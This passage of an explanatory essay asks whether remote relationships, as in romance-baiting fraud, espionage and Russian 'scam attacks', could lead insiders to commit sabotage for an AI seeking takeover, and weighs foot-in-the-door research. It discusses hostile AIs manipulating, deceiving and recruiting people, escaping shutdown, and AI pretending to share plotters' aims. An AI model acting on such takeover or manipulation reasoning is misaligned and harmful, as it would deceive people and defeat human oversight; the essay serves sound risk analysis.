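# Can a remote relationship lead someone to commit sabotage? Trust, escalation and the limits of AI recruitment

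## Remote cultivation and what it reliably obtains

Remote cultivation means building a person's trust over time by text, voice or video alone, in order to ask something of them later. Fraud gangs use it to get money and intelligence services to get secrets. The person being cultivated is the target, and whoever runs the relationship and makes the requests is the handler. Handlers have nearly always been human, but a target who never meets the handler in person receives only messages and occasional calls, and software can now produce both.

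An AI that acts only through computers can write, persuade, pay people and run other software, but it can't do physical work. Some steps towards an AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will, may pass through chokepoints, where a human has to act physically because nobody can do the job through a computer. The AI would need people to do these jobs, and it might hire, deceive or befriend them. Sabotage is the hard test of how far befriending can go. It means deliberate physical damage or disruption, so handing over money or information doesn't count. The hardest case is sabotage by an insider, someone whose job gives them authorised access to a protected place or system.

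Almost nobody has directly studied whether a remote relationship can lead someone to commit sabotage. There is plenty of evidence about what people already obtain through remote relationships, but nearly all of it concerns money and information.

### Romance-baiting, stage by stage

The most industrialized form of remote cultivation is romance-baiting, a fraud that builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. It is also called pig-butchering, a name many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside the business in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs forced to do the work, and with five victims of the fraud. The paper divides the fraud into three stages.

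Workers with invented identities first make contact by sending messages in bulk, often posing as a wrong number or a match on a dating site, and quickly drop anyone who looks unpromising. They then spend weeks or months building trust with those who remain. The worker writes often enough to become part of the victim's day, shares an invented life story, and takes an interest in the victim's life. The worker gradually brings up money, as something they happen to be good at making. Extraction begins only after this. The victim puts a modest sum into a fake trading platform, sees a profit, and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look sound. The gang then presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to take the money out, the gang invents fees and account freezes to get more, and it carries on until the victim has nothing left or walks away.

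The labour is lopsided. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, Gressel's team found that 87% worked on contact and trust-building, while the remaining 13% handled extraction along with management, laundering and technology. Once a worker has won a victim's trust, a senior colleague takes over the conversation. So the person who earned the trust is usually not the one who spends it, and the fraud works anyway. That suggests the victim's attachment is to the persona, and that it can survive a change of author. (In the same team's week-long experiment, an AI partner obtained more compliance than human operators did.)

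The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. None of its categories covers romance-baiting alone. Much of it is probably counted under cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion, more than any other source of loss, but some of those victims were drawn in by an advertisement or an investment group and may never have been courted. A separate category for confidence and romance fraud holds 23,159 complaints and $929 million in losses, up from $672 million in 2024. The average loss in that category was about $40,000 a complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

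These sums measure what a distant friend can make someone believe better than what the friend can make them do. In 2025 an FBI operation named Level Up notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. These decisions took enormous trust, but as far as the victims knew, they would hurt nobody and make the victims richer, so the fraud never had to overcome a victim's conscience.

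A second reason for caution is that romance-baiting is reliable only across many targets. A gang can approach huge numbers of people and live off the few who pay, whoever they turn out to be. Someone who needs a particular machine switched off in a particular building may have only a few dozen people who could do it. Total losses are almost no guide to the chance of success with any one of them, because nobody publishes how many people ignored the same opening message, or chatted for a month and then balked (refused, stalled, faked the task or reported the handler when a request went too far).

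Two items in the same FBI report come closer to physical action. About 725 complaints in 2025 concerned frauds in which couriers collected cash or precious metals from victims, who lost $311.8 million in total, or some $430,000 each. These victims had to gather the valuables and hand them over in person, but the callers typically posed as officials or technical support staff, so they relied on authority or alarm more than affection. The other item is a March 2025 case in which investigators were tracing more than $1.3 million that an elderly Missourian had wired to a false account while closing on a property. The account's owner turned out to be another fraud victim, who had been instructed to send $1 million on to Hong Kong and apparently didn't know that this was helping to steal from others.

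### What affection has yielded in espionage

Spying is a better test than fraud because a person who passes secrets generally knows that it is wrong, and because spying involves insiders. The clearest recent case of an insider being cultivated remotely is that of David Slater, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel and civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He held a Top Secret clearance and attended classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine.

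From about February to April 2022, Slater wrote on a foreign dating site to someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. According to the Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, this person regularly asked him for sensitive and classified information and called him her "secret informant love". He sent information classified as Secret, including material on military targets and Russian capabilities. Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, written for the Air Force's investigative service, reports that investigators found he had also passed on US officials' travel plans. Slater pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of conspiracy to disclose national defence information, which carries up to ten years in prison. In exchange, prosecutors dropped two other counts, according to AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced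 to nearly 6 years* (2025). On 8 October 2025 a federal court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and a year of supervised release.

Slater had a long military career behind him and, as the US attorney pointed out, every reason to recognise what was happening. The exchange lasted only about three months, and the contact's requests were open enough to include the word "secret" in the endearments. The case shows that a relationship conducted only by text can lead an insider at one of the most closely guarded institutions in the United States to commit a serious crime. But Slater's crime was typing on a dating site what he had heard in a briefing room, and the court papers describe no request for anything else. Nobody knows what he would have done if asked to break something.

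Handlers have obtained more through affection when they could meet the target in person. During the Cold War the HVA, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, sent men the press called Romeos into West Germany under false identities to court women who worked in government offices in Bonn, many of them secretaries. Some of the relationships lasted for years and a few led to marriage. The women passed on documents, some believing that the man worked for a friendly Western service. Gabriele Gast met her East German lover in 1968 while doing doctoral research. She joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service as an analyst in 1973 and supplied the HVA until her arrest in 1990.

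The Romeos, often the first example people cite to argue that love can make anyone do anything, courted their targets with dinners, holidays and shared beds, none of which a remote handler can offer. Their cases are therefore evidence about attachment at its strongest. Even so, these relationships, which in Gast's case lasted two decades, are best known for yielding documents rather than sabotage.

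Single cases are vivid, so it helps to know how common this motive is. Katherine Herbig, working for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), compiled 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. In Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, the relevant category is "ingratiation", meaning the wish to win the favour of a family member, a friend or a handler. It comes out as a minor motive on one count and a rising one on another:

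| Began spying | People | Ingratiation the sole or primary motive | Ingratiation a motive of any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 6 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 7 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 7 | 22 |

Personal attachment was the main motive for 19 of the 209 spies, or about one in eleven, compared with 102 for money. In the most recent group, though, wanting to please another person was one of several motives for a third of the spies. Both figures for attachment overstate what a remote handler could expect, because few of these people were pleasing somebody they had never met. The category includes wives who helped their husbands and a son who helped his imprisoned father. Herbig's coders also had to infer motives from press reports and court records.

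Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979, probably formed an intense bond with his Russian handlers, though he avoided meeting them and dealt with them by letter and hidden package. In a letter of March 2000 he complained, "I get silence. I hate silence," and Herbig compares his tone in another letter to that of a lover who fears rejection. Hanssen had volunteered to spy without being courted, but his letters show that a bond this intense can grow and last with almost no physical contact.

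Herbig also explains persuasively why such bonds work. Spies very often describe what they did as helping. The friend's gratitude is immediate, while the damage is distant, abstract and may never happen, so the spy can think of the act as a favour. Requests can also grow. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, had a friend named Tai Shen Kuo who took him to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas. Kuo, who was working for a Chinese intelligence contact, asked first for unclassified reports and later for secret ones. In a hidden-camera video, Bergersen worries that he will go to jail and then lets Kuo copy the report, so he plainly understood the risk when he gave way. He was sentenced to 57 months in prison. He thought the material was going to Taiwan, and his main motive was money, so affection only partly explains what he did.

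Sabotage cannot appear in Herbig's data as an offence in its own right. Her five types of espionage are classic espionage, leaks, acting as a foreign government's agent, export violations and economic espionage, and in her basic model the offender conveys information or items to someone who should not have them. A person who wrecked a turbine for a foreign lover would not be included for that act. An appendix treats sabotage as a separate insider threat and summarises a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University comparison of spies with insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. The comparison made six observations that applied to both groups, including personal predispositions, stressful events beforehand and worrying behaviour that others could have noticed. None of the six concerns an attachment to an outsider.

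Sabotage does appear in newer European data, but with a different kind of recruit. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe, 47 of whom had links to Russia. A summary on Breached.company, a secondary source that deserves some caution, lists the study's ten types of spy, one of which combines espionage with crimes such as smuggling, drug trafficking and sabotage. That type sounds more like a career criminal than like Slater. Russia's recent covert actions in Europe have also relied on cheap, low-level agents, 145 of whom make up the dataset behind *Russia's low-level agents*.

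The espionage record contains many people who gave up secrets for someone they cared about, but no clear case of someone who committed sabotage for that reason. Targets may balk at sabotage, or handlers may seldom ask for it. An intelligence service with a source in a ministry wants next month's documents too, and it would soon lose a source who damaged the building. If handlers seldom ask, the gap mostly reflects what intelligence services want, and it offers little reassurance about a handler that needs only one destructive act. The espionage data can't show which explanation is right, because that would take records of targets refusing to commit sabotage, and refusals rarely reach court.

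### A ladder of requests

The requests a handler might make can be arranged in five steps: money, information, a petty act such as spraying a slogan on a wall, damage at an unguarded place such as a car park, and damage by an insider at a guarded place. Each step differs from its neighbours in several respects.

| Request | Harm to others, as the person sees it | Legal penalty | Presence | Skill | Time for second thoughts |
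|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None; the person expects to gain | Usually none | Rarely needed | None | Moments for each payment |
| Information | Real but distant | Years in prison if it is classified | Not needed for the handover | Ordinary job access | Moments for each message |
| Petty act | Visible and slight | Often a fine | Needed | None | The journey there |
| Damage at an unguarded place | Visible and serious; bystanders may be at risk | Long imprisonment | Needed | A little | Preparation, the journey and the act |
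| Damage by an insider at a guarded place | Visible and serious; may reach colleagues and the public | Long imprisonment, with few other suspects | Needed, under observation | Knowledge of the site | Possibly days, among colleagues |

The steps of escalation are unevenly spaced, and ranking them by legal penalty changes their order. Slater risked ten years in prison for his messages, while someone who sprays a slogan on a wall may risk no more than a fine. If fear of punishment were what stopped people, petty vandalism ought to be easier to obtain than military secrets. The penalties rise again for sabotage proper. US federal law sets five to twenty years for burning down a building used in commerce, and up to twenty for causing major damage to an energy facility. But people who pass secrets have accepted risks of that order, so legal danger alone is a poor explanation for why a remote recruiter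 might be unable to obtain sabotage.

Physical presence looks more important. Even a petty act of sabotage, unlike passing information, requires a person to go somewhere and do something physical where others might see. Nearly everything that romance-baiting gangs obtain, and everything that Slater gave, required no such act. Someone can send a message on impulse and regret it a minute later, when it is too late. If an act requires a journey, the person has time to reconsider before doing it, and the handler may not be talking to them when they do.

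The next large change is in the harm. Herbig's spies could tell themselves that they were helping a friend, partly because they never saw anyone suffer for it. That is much harder to believe in front of a fire. How much harder is an open question, since people can also persuade themselves that a target deserves it or that the place is empty. It also depends on what the person thinks is happening. The account holder who was told to send $1 million to Hong Kong did grave harm while carrying out what seemed to him or her a request from the lowest rung of the ladder. The same would be true of an unwitting saboteur, someone who does the damaging act under a false belief about what it is or whom it serves. For such a person, most of the moral distance between the rungs disappears, although he or she must still be present to do the act.

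Skill matters least for the insider, who already knows the equipment but has to act around colleagues. Slater could repeat a briefing without disrupting anything at Strategic Command. If an insider breaks equipment, colleagues will look into it, and the list of people who had access is short. Some sites also apply a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together on any critical step, so a handler who has completely won over one insider still needs a second person.

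## Three views on whether it can reach sabotage

Most of the arguments about whether a remote handler could lead someone to commit sabotage come from writers on other subjects: terrorists coached over the internet, telephone scams, military coups, and whether AI could overpower humanity at all. They support three positions. The first is that remote handlers may be unable to get people to go as far as sabotage. The second is that there may be no firm limit on how far they can get people to go. The third is that such a limit may matter little because an AI could find a way round it.

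### The case for a ceiling

John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in 2017 that distance severely limits anyone who tries to direct violence by message. Islamic State was losing territory at the time and could no longer easily bring foreign fighters in or send trained ones home. A few of its operatives had begun coaching sympathisers abroad online, giving practical instructions as well as encouragement. Some analysts called this a game changer because attackers could now get help online that had once required a physical network. Mueller thought the coaches had a dismal record, largely because of the method itself.

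Mueller argued that a coach who never meets a recruit has little or no control over what the recruit does, and can't properly judge how committed or able the person is. Many of the people these coaches reached were gullible, careless, talkative or mentally troubled, and a coach in another country may not notice these problems, let alone make up for them. Mueller draws on Michael Kenney, who concluded that would-be terrorists have no substitute for direct training and experience on the ground. The coach doesn't know local conditions either, so the advice is often poor. That leaves the coach with only encouragement to offer, and Islamic State's propaganda was already supplying plenty of it.

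Mueller's other main argument is that police can infiltrate remote recruitment. People who already know each other can encrypt their messages, but strangers first have to find each other, usually in places that investigators also watch. An undercover officer can pose as a recruit or a fellow plotter, and the coach has no good way to check. The officer also has the advantage of being able to turn up in person.

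Mueller's recruits were sympathisers before anyone coached them, so reluctance does not explain why, in his view, most achieved very little. If he is right, a handler who starts with an ordinary person has to make that person willing and also get a competent act out of someone untrained.

Sarah Boches and Matthew Levitt find a similar weakness in Iran's recruitment of Israelis. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy*, written after the twelve-day war of 2025, contrasts Israel's slow vetting and training of recruits with Iran's "shotgun recruitment online", typically of people short of money. Few of Iran's recruits have met a handler or been trained. Israel's recruits inside Iran helped smuggle in vehicles that Israel then used against air defences, while Iran's have stayed at the margins of Israeli society. People who believe there is a ceiling on remote recruitment can see this as nearly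 the same task attempted in two ways, with the results they would expect.

However, vetting and training may be only part of the explanation, because Israel also put its own operatives into Iran and supplied specialised equipment. Boches and Levitt do not claim that Iran's method has a fixed limit. They report that Israeli authorities stopped several murder plots only at the last minute, and they think the authorities are right to take the threat seriously.

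A target who was courted and had no prior wish to harm anyone is a different case. Here the ceiling view needs an argument about the relationship itself, which neither Mueller nor Boches and Levitt supply. A remote friendship depends on a story about who the friend is. In romance-baiting, every request fits the story of a kind and successful person who wants you to share in their success. David Slater's contact claimed to be a woman in a country at war, so even questions about military plans made some sense. It is much harder to think of a story in which a loving friend needs you to break something at work. The simplest explanation for that request is that the friend is not a friend, and a target who concludes this loses the trust needed to go along with it.

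Distance makes this worse for the handler, who can't read the target's face, calm them on the way to the act, or stop them from closing the app. A target who refuses also has a written record to show a security officer. A single refusal can therefore waste months of the handler's work and perhaps end the chance of approaching anyone else at the site.

An AI handler would avoid some of these difficulties. Bad advice and ignorance of local conditions are failings of particular coaches, and a capable AI could probably do better on both. Unlike a human coach with other recruits, it could also be available at any hour. But it would still have to approach strangers, any of whom might be a police officer, and it could not reassure a nervous recruit in person or demonstrate a job that people learn only by practice. The argument about the shocking request is the least certain, because it depends on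 the request coming suddenly and the target recognizing what it is.

### The case against a firm ceiling

Harry Stevens, a researcher on Russian affairs, questions both assumptions. In *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he describes the "scam attack", in which callers manipulate ordinary people into harming their own country. The only confirmed cases are in Russia. Stevens thinks it very likely that Ukrainian government agents carry out or assist the attacks, but says nobody can confidently attribute any single attack.

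These callers do not need to build much trust, because many victims already trust the officials the callers impersonate. A large majority of Russians tell pollsters that the security services deserve trust, and the government has told Russians for years that enemies are at work everywhere. A caller who passes for a security officer can therefore present an act of destruction as a service to the state. Stevens argues that the Kremlin can't easily remove this weakness, since it relies on the same beliefs to justify the war and the powers of its security services. Other callers use fear, convincing victims that only obedience will bring back lost savings or prevent a prosecution. Neither method requires the victim to feel affection for the caller.

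If this is how it works, a shocking request doesn't have to end the relationship, because the caller has given the target a way of seeing it that makes it not shocking. Stevens points to an escalation from arson to bombings and concludes that growing sophistication lets scammers "convince targets of ever more extreme things".

He also expects AI to widen the practice. The work takes a lot of time. Callers spoke to one 82-year-old victim 155 times in nine days. It also takes many people who speak the victim's language well enough to pass for officials. Voice imitation and machine translation would let a much smaller staff work in many languages, and AI could make it easier to find people likely to believe a given story. Organisations that could never have staffed such a campaign might then be able to run one.

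Stevens qualifies this argument more than his conclusion suggests. He thinks relying on gullible people probably limits how complex and damaging the attacks can be, and he finds no substantial evidence of strategic damage. Most of the buildings attacked were minor recruitment offices. In the recent, more violent cases, the callers seem to have had help from people inside the country, so those attacks were not wholly remote. He is also unsure how well the method would work in other countries, because Americans, for example, trust their government less and might be slower to obey someone claiming to be an officer.

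Stevens's argument and Mueller's are less opposed than they look, because Stevens is mainly concerned with how extreme an act a caller can obtain, and Mueller with how difficult an act a distant recruit can carry out. A stranger on the telephone might persuade someone to do a terrible thing that requires no skill or access, and still be unable to get a moderately difficult task done inside a guarded site.

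Writers on AI risk start instead with an AI that has a hostile goal and ask whether the lack of a body would stop it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that it would not. He assumes only that AI can do whatever a person working remotely can do, not that it has superhuman intelligence, and then he estimates how many copies could run. Suppose that training such a system takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares them to a vast and skilled population on another planet that is trying to bring down civilisation using only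 the internet.

He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs share this aim and cooperate. Among other things, he says, they could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises. An AI might tell someone, truthfully, that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. Romance fraud has no equivalent, because the target of this offer would know who was asking and roughly why.

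Karnofsky gives these allies mostly dull work. They would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs could run somewhere the authorities could not easily recognise or shut down. He also imagines AIs threatening political leaders and the heads of AI companies. Physical force comes later, from robots and weapons. He argues well that AI could find human helpers, but he says much less about whether those helpers would commit sabotage, since his scenario hardly requires it.

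One could also argue from his numbers that a handler with millions of contacts needs only a few to say yes. This argument works very well for some purposes and badly for others. If each of *n* people would agree with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would eventually damage something for a remote friend. (The figure is invented; nobody knows the real one.) A gang that cultivates 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of finding at least one saboteur, whereas an AI that cultivates ten million would find a hundred on average.

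Scale helps a handler who can choose among many sites far more than one who needs a particular site. If the handler needs somebody at a guarded site where 30 people have the right access, the chance of success at the same rate is 0.03%, and more copies of the AI don't help because there is nobody else to ask. Even if each of the 30 were a thousand times more willing than the average person, the chance would be only 26%. With that same willingness, it would fall below 4% if a two-person rule meant the handler had to win over two of them. But if any one of a thousand similar sites would do, the pool would grow to 30,000 people, and the chance would also be 26%, even at the original rate.

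Contacting more people also creates more witnesses. If one in a thousand of those ten million contacts reported the approach, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. That might or might not be enough to expose the campaign, since online fraud continues despite all the complaints the FBI receives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that an escaped AI would have many options. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, includes a story about an escaped AI called Sable. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they wanted to convey this range of options, and that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from among the plausible ones. Elsewhere in the supplement they write that being on a computer connected to the internet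 "isn't much of a limitation". If they are right, evidence that people refuse to commit sabotage for a remote friend would rule out only one of many routes. Their claim is a fair warning against taking too much comfort from a single obstacle, but it is nearly impossible to test and gives no particular reason to expect that an AI would choose to cultivate people.

### Getting round the ceiling

If people nearly always refuse to commit sabotage, their refusal protects a society only as long as anyone who wants to seize power has to rely on people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about how that reliance could end.

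Even a dictator, the argument goes, depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Forethought calls this reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power", and thinks it explains why coups are so rare in mature democracies: soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Sufficiently advanced AI and robots could replace these people with systems that obey one person. Not everyone would have to be replaced, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter with very capable AI might even design and build weapons in secret, without workers who could report it.

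*Liberty by Design* contains much the same argument. Most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can attempt. Companies and governments face a milder version of this limit because they fail if enough of their people leave. After automation, power might rest with the leaders alone.

Both works are about human leaders. The plotters in Forethought's scenarios are heads of state, military officials and executives of AI companies. The analysis extends to AI takeover mainly through a remark that people might unknowingly stage a coup with AI that only pretends to share their aims. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power for themselves. In that scenario, the AI gets the most valuable kind of human help without recruiting anyone, because the plotters came to it with their own plan.

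The replacement argument is somewhat weaker for an AI acting alone. A president who wants obedient robots can order them, push the purchase through and tell the public that national security demands it. An AI with no office or budget would have to wait for humans to automate their armies and factories for their own reasons, or persuade people to help it, which brings back the original problem. Karnofsky thinks waiting might well be enough. He expects that, by default, people will use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps even giving it direct control of robots and weapons, and that hostile AIs will mostly behave until they have a real chance of winning.

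Forethought says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, though it cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot's running costs, about $18 an hour in early 2025, could fall below $1 once factories make them at scale. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the participants discuss a more demanding test, which is whether AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. They would have to run power plants, make repairs and eventually mine quartz and turn it into chips. One participant expects this to come quite late. An AI might seize control well before it could pass that test, but until robots can do the necessary physical jobs, it would need people to do them, so it still matters what people will do for a remote handler.

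A handler who can't persuade a friend to commit sabotage may be able to get round that limit without robots, by using other people. One option is a disposable agent, an untrained person hired, usually online, for one or a few hostile tasks and then abandoned. Another is an unwitting saboteur, who misunderstands what they are doing. Most of Stevens's victims seem to be either unwitting or frightened. Karnofsky also allows for unwitting helpers when he imagines people building robots without knowing that AIs could later take control of them. If hired and deceived people can do whatever a takeover requires, the handler doesn't need to cultivate a loyal insider.

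The hired stranger can't get into a guarded site. The insider can, but is also best placed to know what the equipment does, and so is the hardest to mislead about the act itself.

If automation does remove human reluctance, Forethought wants AI systems to refuse what a decent soldier would refuse. It recommends training them to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, dividing control of military systems among several people, having AI alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and testing for hidden loyalties. Forethought believes these measures could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if work on them starts early enough. It is less clear how well they would work against AI systems that were themselves hostile, because the refusals would have to come from the systems under suspicion.

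### Where the views part

Five disagreements do most of the work in these arguments, and evidence could shift at least four of them.

1. Compliance may or may not grow step by step. Psychologists use the term foot-in-the-door effect for the rise in agreement to a large request after a person has agreed to a small one. If the effect is strong enough, a patient handler need never make a request that shocks. The escalation that Stevens describes doesn't settle this, because it took place over several years and across many victims. The people who carried bombs were not, as far as he reports, people who had earlier agreed to something minor.

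2. The handler's presence may matter a great deal or hardly at all. If a recruit mainly needs instructions and reassurance, a voice in the ear might do nearly as well as a companion, and AI could provide one around the clock. If people need hands-on training, or give way mainly to someone standing next to them, better conversation won't close the gap.

3. People with access may behave differently from everyone else. Insiders have careers to lose, colleagues who might notice, and often some training in how hostile services approach people. Slater had all of these and still gave up secrets. But most of the recruits in the arguments above had no special access to anything, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a control-room engineer, whichever way it points.

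4. The target may not have to know what the act is. The ceiling view is strongest for targets who understand the request, and it loses much of its force if a handler can reliably keep them from understanding it.

5. Nobody agrees on which acts a takeover needs. Karnofsky's AIs can get a long way with helpers who sign leases, and Forethought's plotters need machines that follow orders. If those lists are complete, it hardly matters whether a lonely technician would wreck a turbine for a voice on the telephone. It matters very much if the plan runs through a chokepoint at one guarded site, and no experiment on human obedience can show whether it would.

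## Whether small favours lead people to large harmful acts

Whether a handler could use small favours to lead someone to sabotage depends partly on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1960s. It is usually modest, and nearly all the experiments follow one harmless request with another. There is much less research on whether people can be led from a harmless act to a harmful one, or from a small wrong to a large one, and some of the findings conflict.

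### The 1966 experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, published the founding experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first, a caller who claimed to represent a consumer group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked eight simple questions about the household products they used. Three days later the women received a much larger request, to let five or six men into their home for two hours to list every household product they owned, free to go through the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

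Freedman and Fraser added two groups to find out which part of the first call mattered. Some women agreed to answer questions that the caller then never asked, and 33% of them later accepted the visit. Others only heard a description of the consumer group, and 28% of them accepted. These figures are rough, with 36 women in each group, but they suggest that doing the small favour mattered more than agreeing to it or getting used to the caller.

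In the second experiment, researchers asked residents on their doorsteps either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person, supposedly from another group, asked them to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of people with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who were first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. In the other three groups, where the first favour differed from the second in kind, subject or both, just under half agreed.

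The first experiment worked entirely by telephone, so the effect doesn't depend on meeting anyone. In the second, the large request came from a stranger, so the effect doesn't depend on a relationship either. A handler may therefore not need months of affection to produce it, but the experiments don't show what affection would add. They also measured only what people said they would do. No team of men arrived and no large signs went up, so nobody had the chance to agree and then back out. Someone who balked might stall or fake the task, and the results would not have shown either.

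### Why a small favour might matter

Psychologists still disagree about why the effect occurs, and the explanations have different implications for sabotage. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews the research and identifies six processes that a small first request might set off. The best known is self-perception, in which people infer what they are like from what they have just done, so a woman who signs a petition comes to think of herself as helpful. Consistency is the wish to answer as one did before, and commitment is the sense of being bound to a course once one has started on it. The other three are conformity, the explanations people give themselves for having agreed, and reactance, which is the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them and which works against the person making the request. Burger argues that the six processes together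 can explain why the technique sometimes works and sometimes fails.

If small favours lead to larger ones mainly through self-perception, their effect on sabotage depends on the self-image they create. A target who has run errands for an online friend may come to see himself as generous, which would give him good reason to refuse to set fire to a warehouse. But if he comes to see himself as someone who does whatever this friend needs, he would be more inclined to agree. The experiments provide little evidence about which self-image forms, because the second request was nearly always something a generous person would accept. Explanations based on consistency have a similar gap, since sabotage is consistent with the earlier favours only if the target sees them all as the same kind of act, such as acts of loyalty.

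Some of the best evidence for self-perception comes from paying people for the initial favour. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, gave some participants $1 for signing a petition about homelessness. These participants were less likely than unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, apparently because they could attribute their signing to the money. Two days later, fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive.

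Self-perception theory predicts that a more demanding first favour should work better, because people learn more about themselves from it. James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon tested this in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They found no such relationship and judged the theory seriously flawed. They did find that the effect depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive.

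The payment result fits poorly with the idea that a handler could start someone on small paid jobs and gradually turn them into a willing accomplice. Someone who does the first job for money learns little about themselves except that they will do it for money. The handler could still pay for the second job, and these experiments don't show that this would fail. They do suggest that when real recruits take on more serious tasks for higher pay, the pay alone may explain why.

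### How large the effect is

Dillard and his colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one. They also found that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, such as a charity or public safety, which is reason enough to be cautious about applying the result to sabotage.

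*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent and somewhat larger estimate. Its first meta-analysis covered 217 results from 31,242 people who had performed, recalled or imagined a good deed and then had a chance to behave well or badly. The good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the gap between the two groups was 0.44 standard deviations (g = −0.44, with the minus sign meaning a shift towards good behaviour). This effect is a little above the middle of the range for social psychology.

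This estimate may be too high. It rests on 37 results, typically from samples of fewer than 80 people. Ferguson and colleagues obtained unpublished studies, which tend to find weaker effects, but none of these were foot-in-the-door studies. The effect also varied a great deal between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a small first request would make people less likely to agree to the large one in roughly one setting in ten.

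The effect also seems to depend on time and place. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeating the original Freedman and Fraser procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. The paper also notes that no later study has obtained an effect as large as the one from 1966. The researchers attribute this to the procedure's close resemblance to everyday situations, which presumably means that people have had practice in dealing with it. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect has vanished, but the original 76% is clearly a poor guide to what a handler could expect today.

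A small favour with an effect of ordinary size would lead few extra people to agree to a request that almost everyone refuses. The following figures are illustrative. A correlation of 0.15, slightly below Dillard's estimate, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, meaning that the favour multiplies the odds of agreement (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by that amount. If 30% of people would have agreed anyway, the odds rise from 0.43 to about 0.74, and agreement rises to about 43%. If only 1% would have agreed anyway, agreement rises to about 1.7%.

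| Size of effect | Odds multiplied by | Agreement starting at 30% | Agreement starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.15 | 1.7 | 43% | 1.7% |
| Estimate of Ferguson and colleagues | 2.2 | 49% | 2.2% |
| Freedman and Fraser's matching signs | 16 | 87% | 14% |

So a technique that looks powerful when a charity uses it may do very little to increase agreement to a request that nearly everyone refuses. But even a small increase can matter to a handler with a fixed pool of candidates. Suppose again that each of the 30 people with the right access to the guarded site has a 1% chance of agreeing. Raising that to 1.7% would lift the chance of finding at least one willing insider from 26% to about 40%. If a two-person rule required two willing insiders, the chance of finding them would rise from under 4% to about 9%.

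These estimates depend on the odds ratio staying the same when the request becomes far more serious, and nobody knows whether it does. If the raw correlation stayed at 0.15 instead, an agreement rate of 30% would rise to about 45%, much as before, but a rate of 1% would rise to nearly 7%. The choice of assumption therefore makes little difference for the kind of request psychologists have studied, but a fourfold difference for the kind that matters here. The effect could also disappear, since Dillard and his colleagues found that it needs a prosocial topic.

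### Who asks, and when

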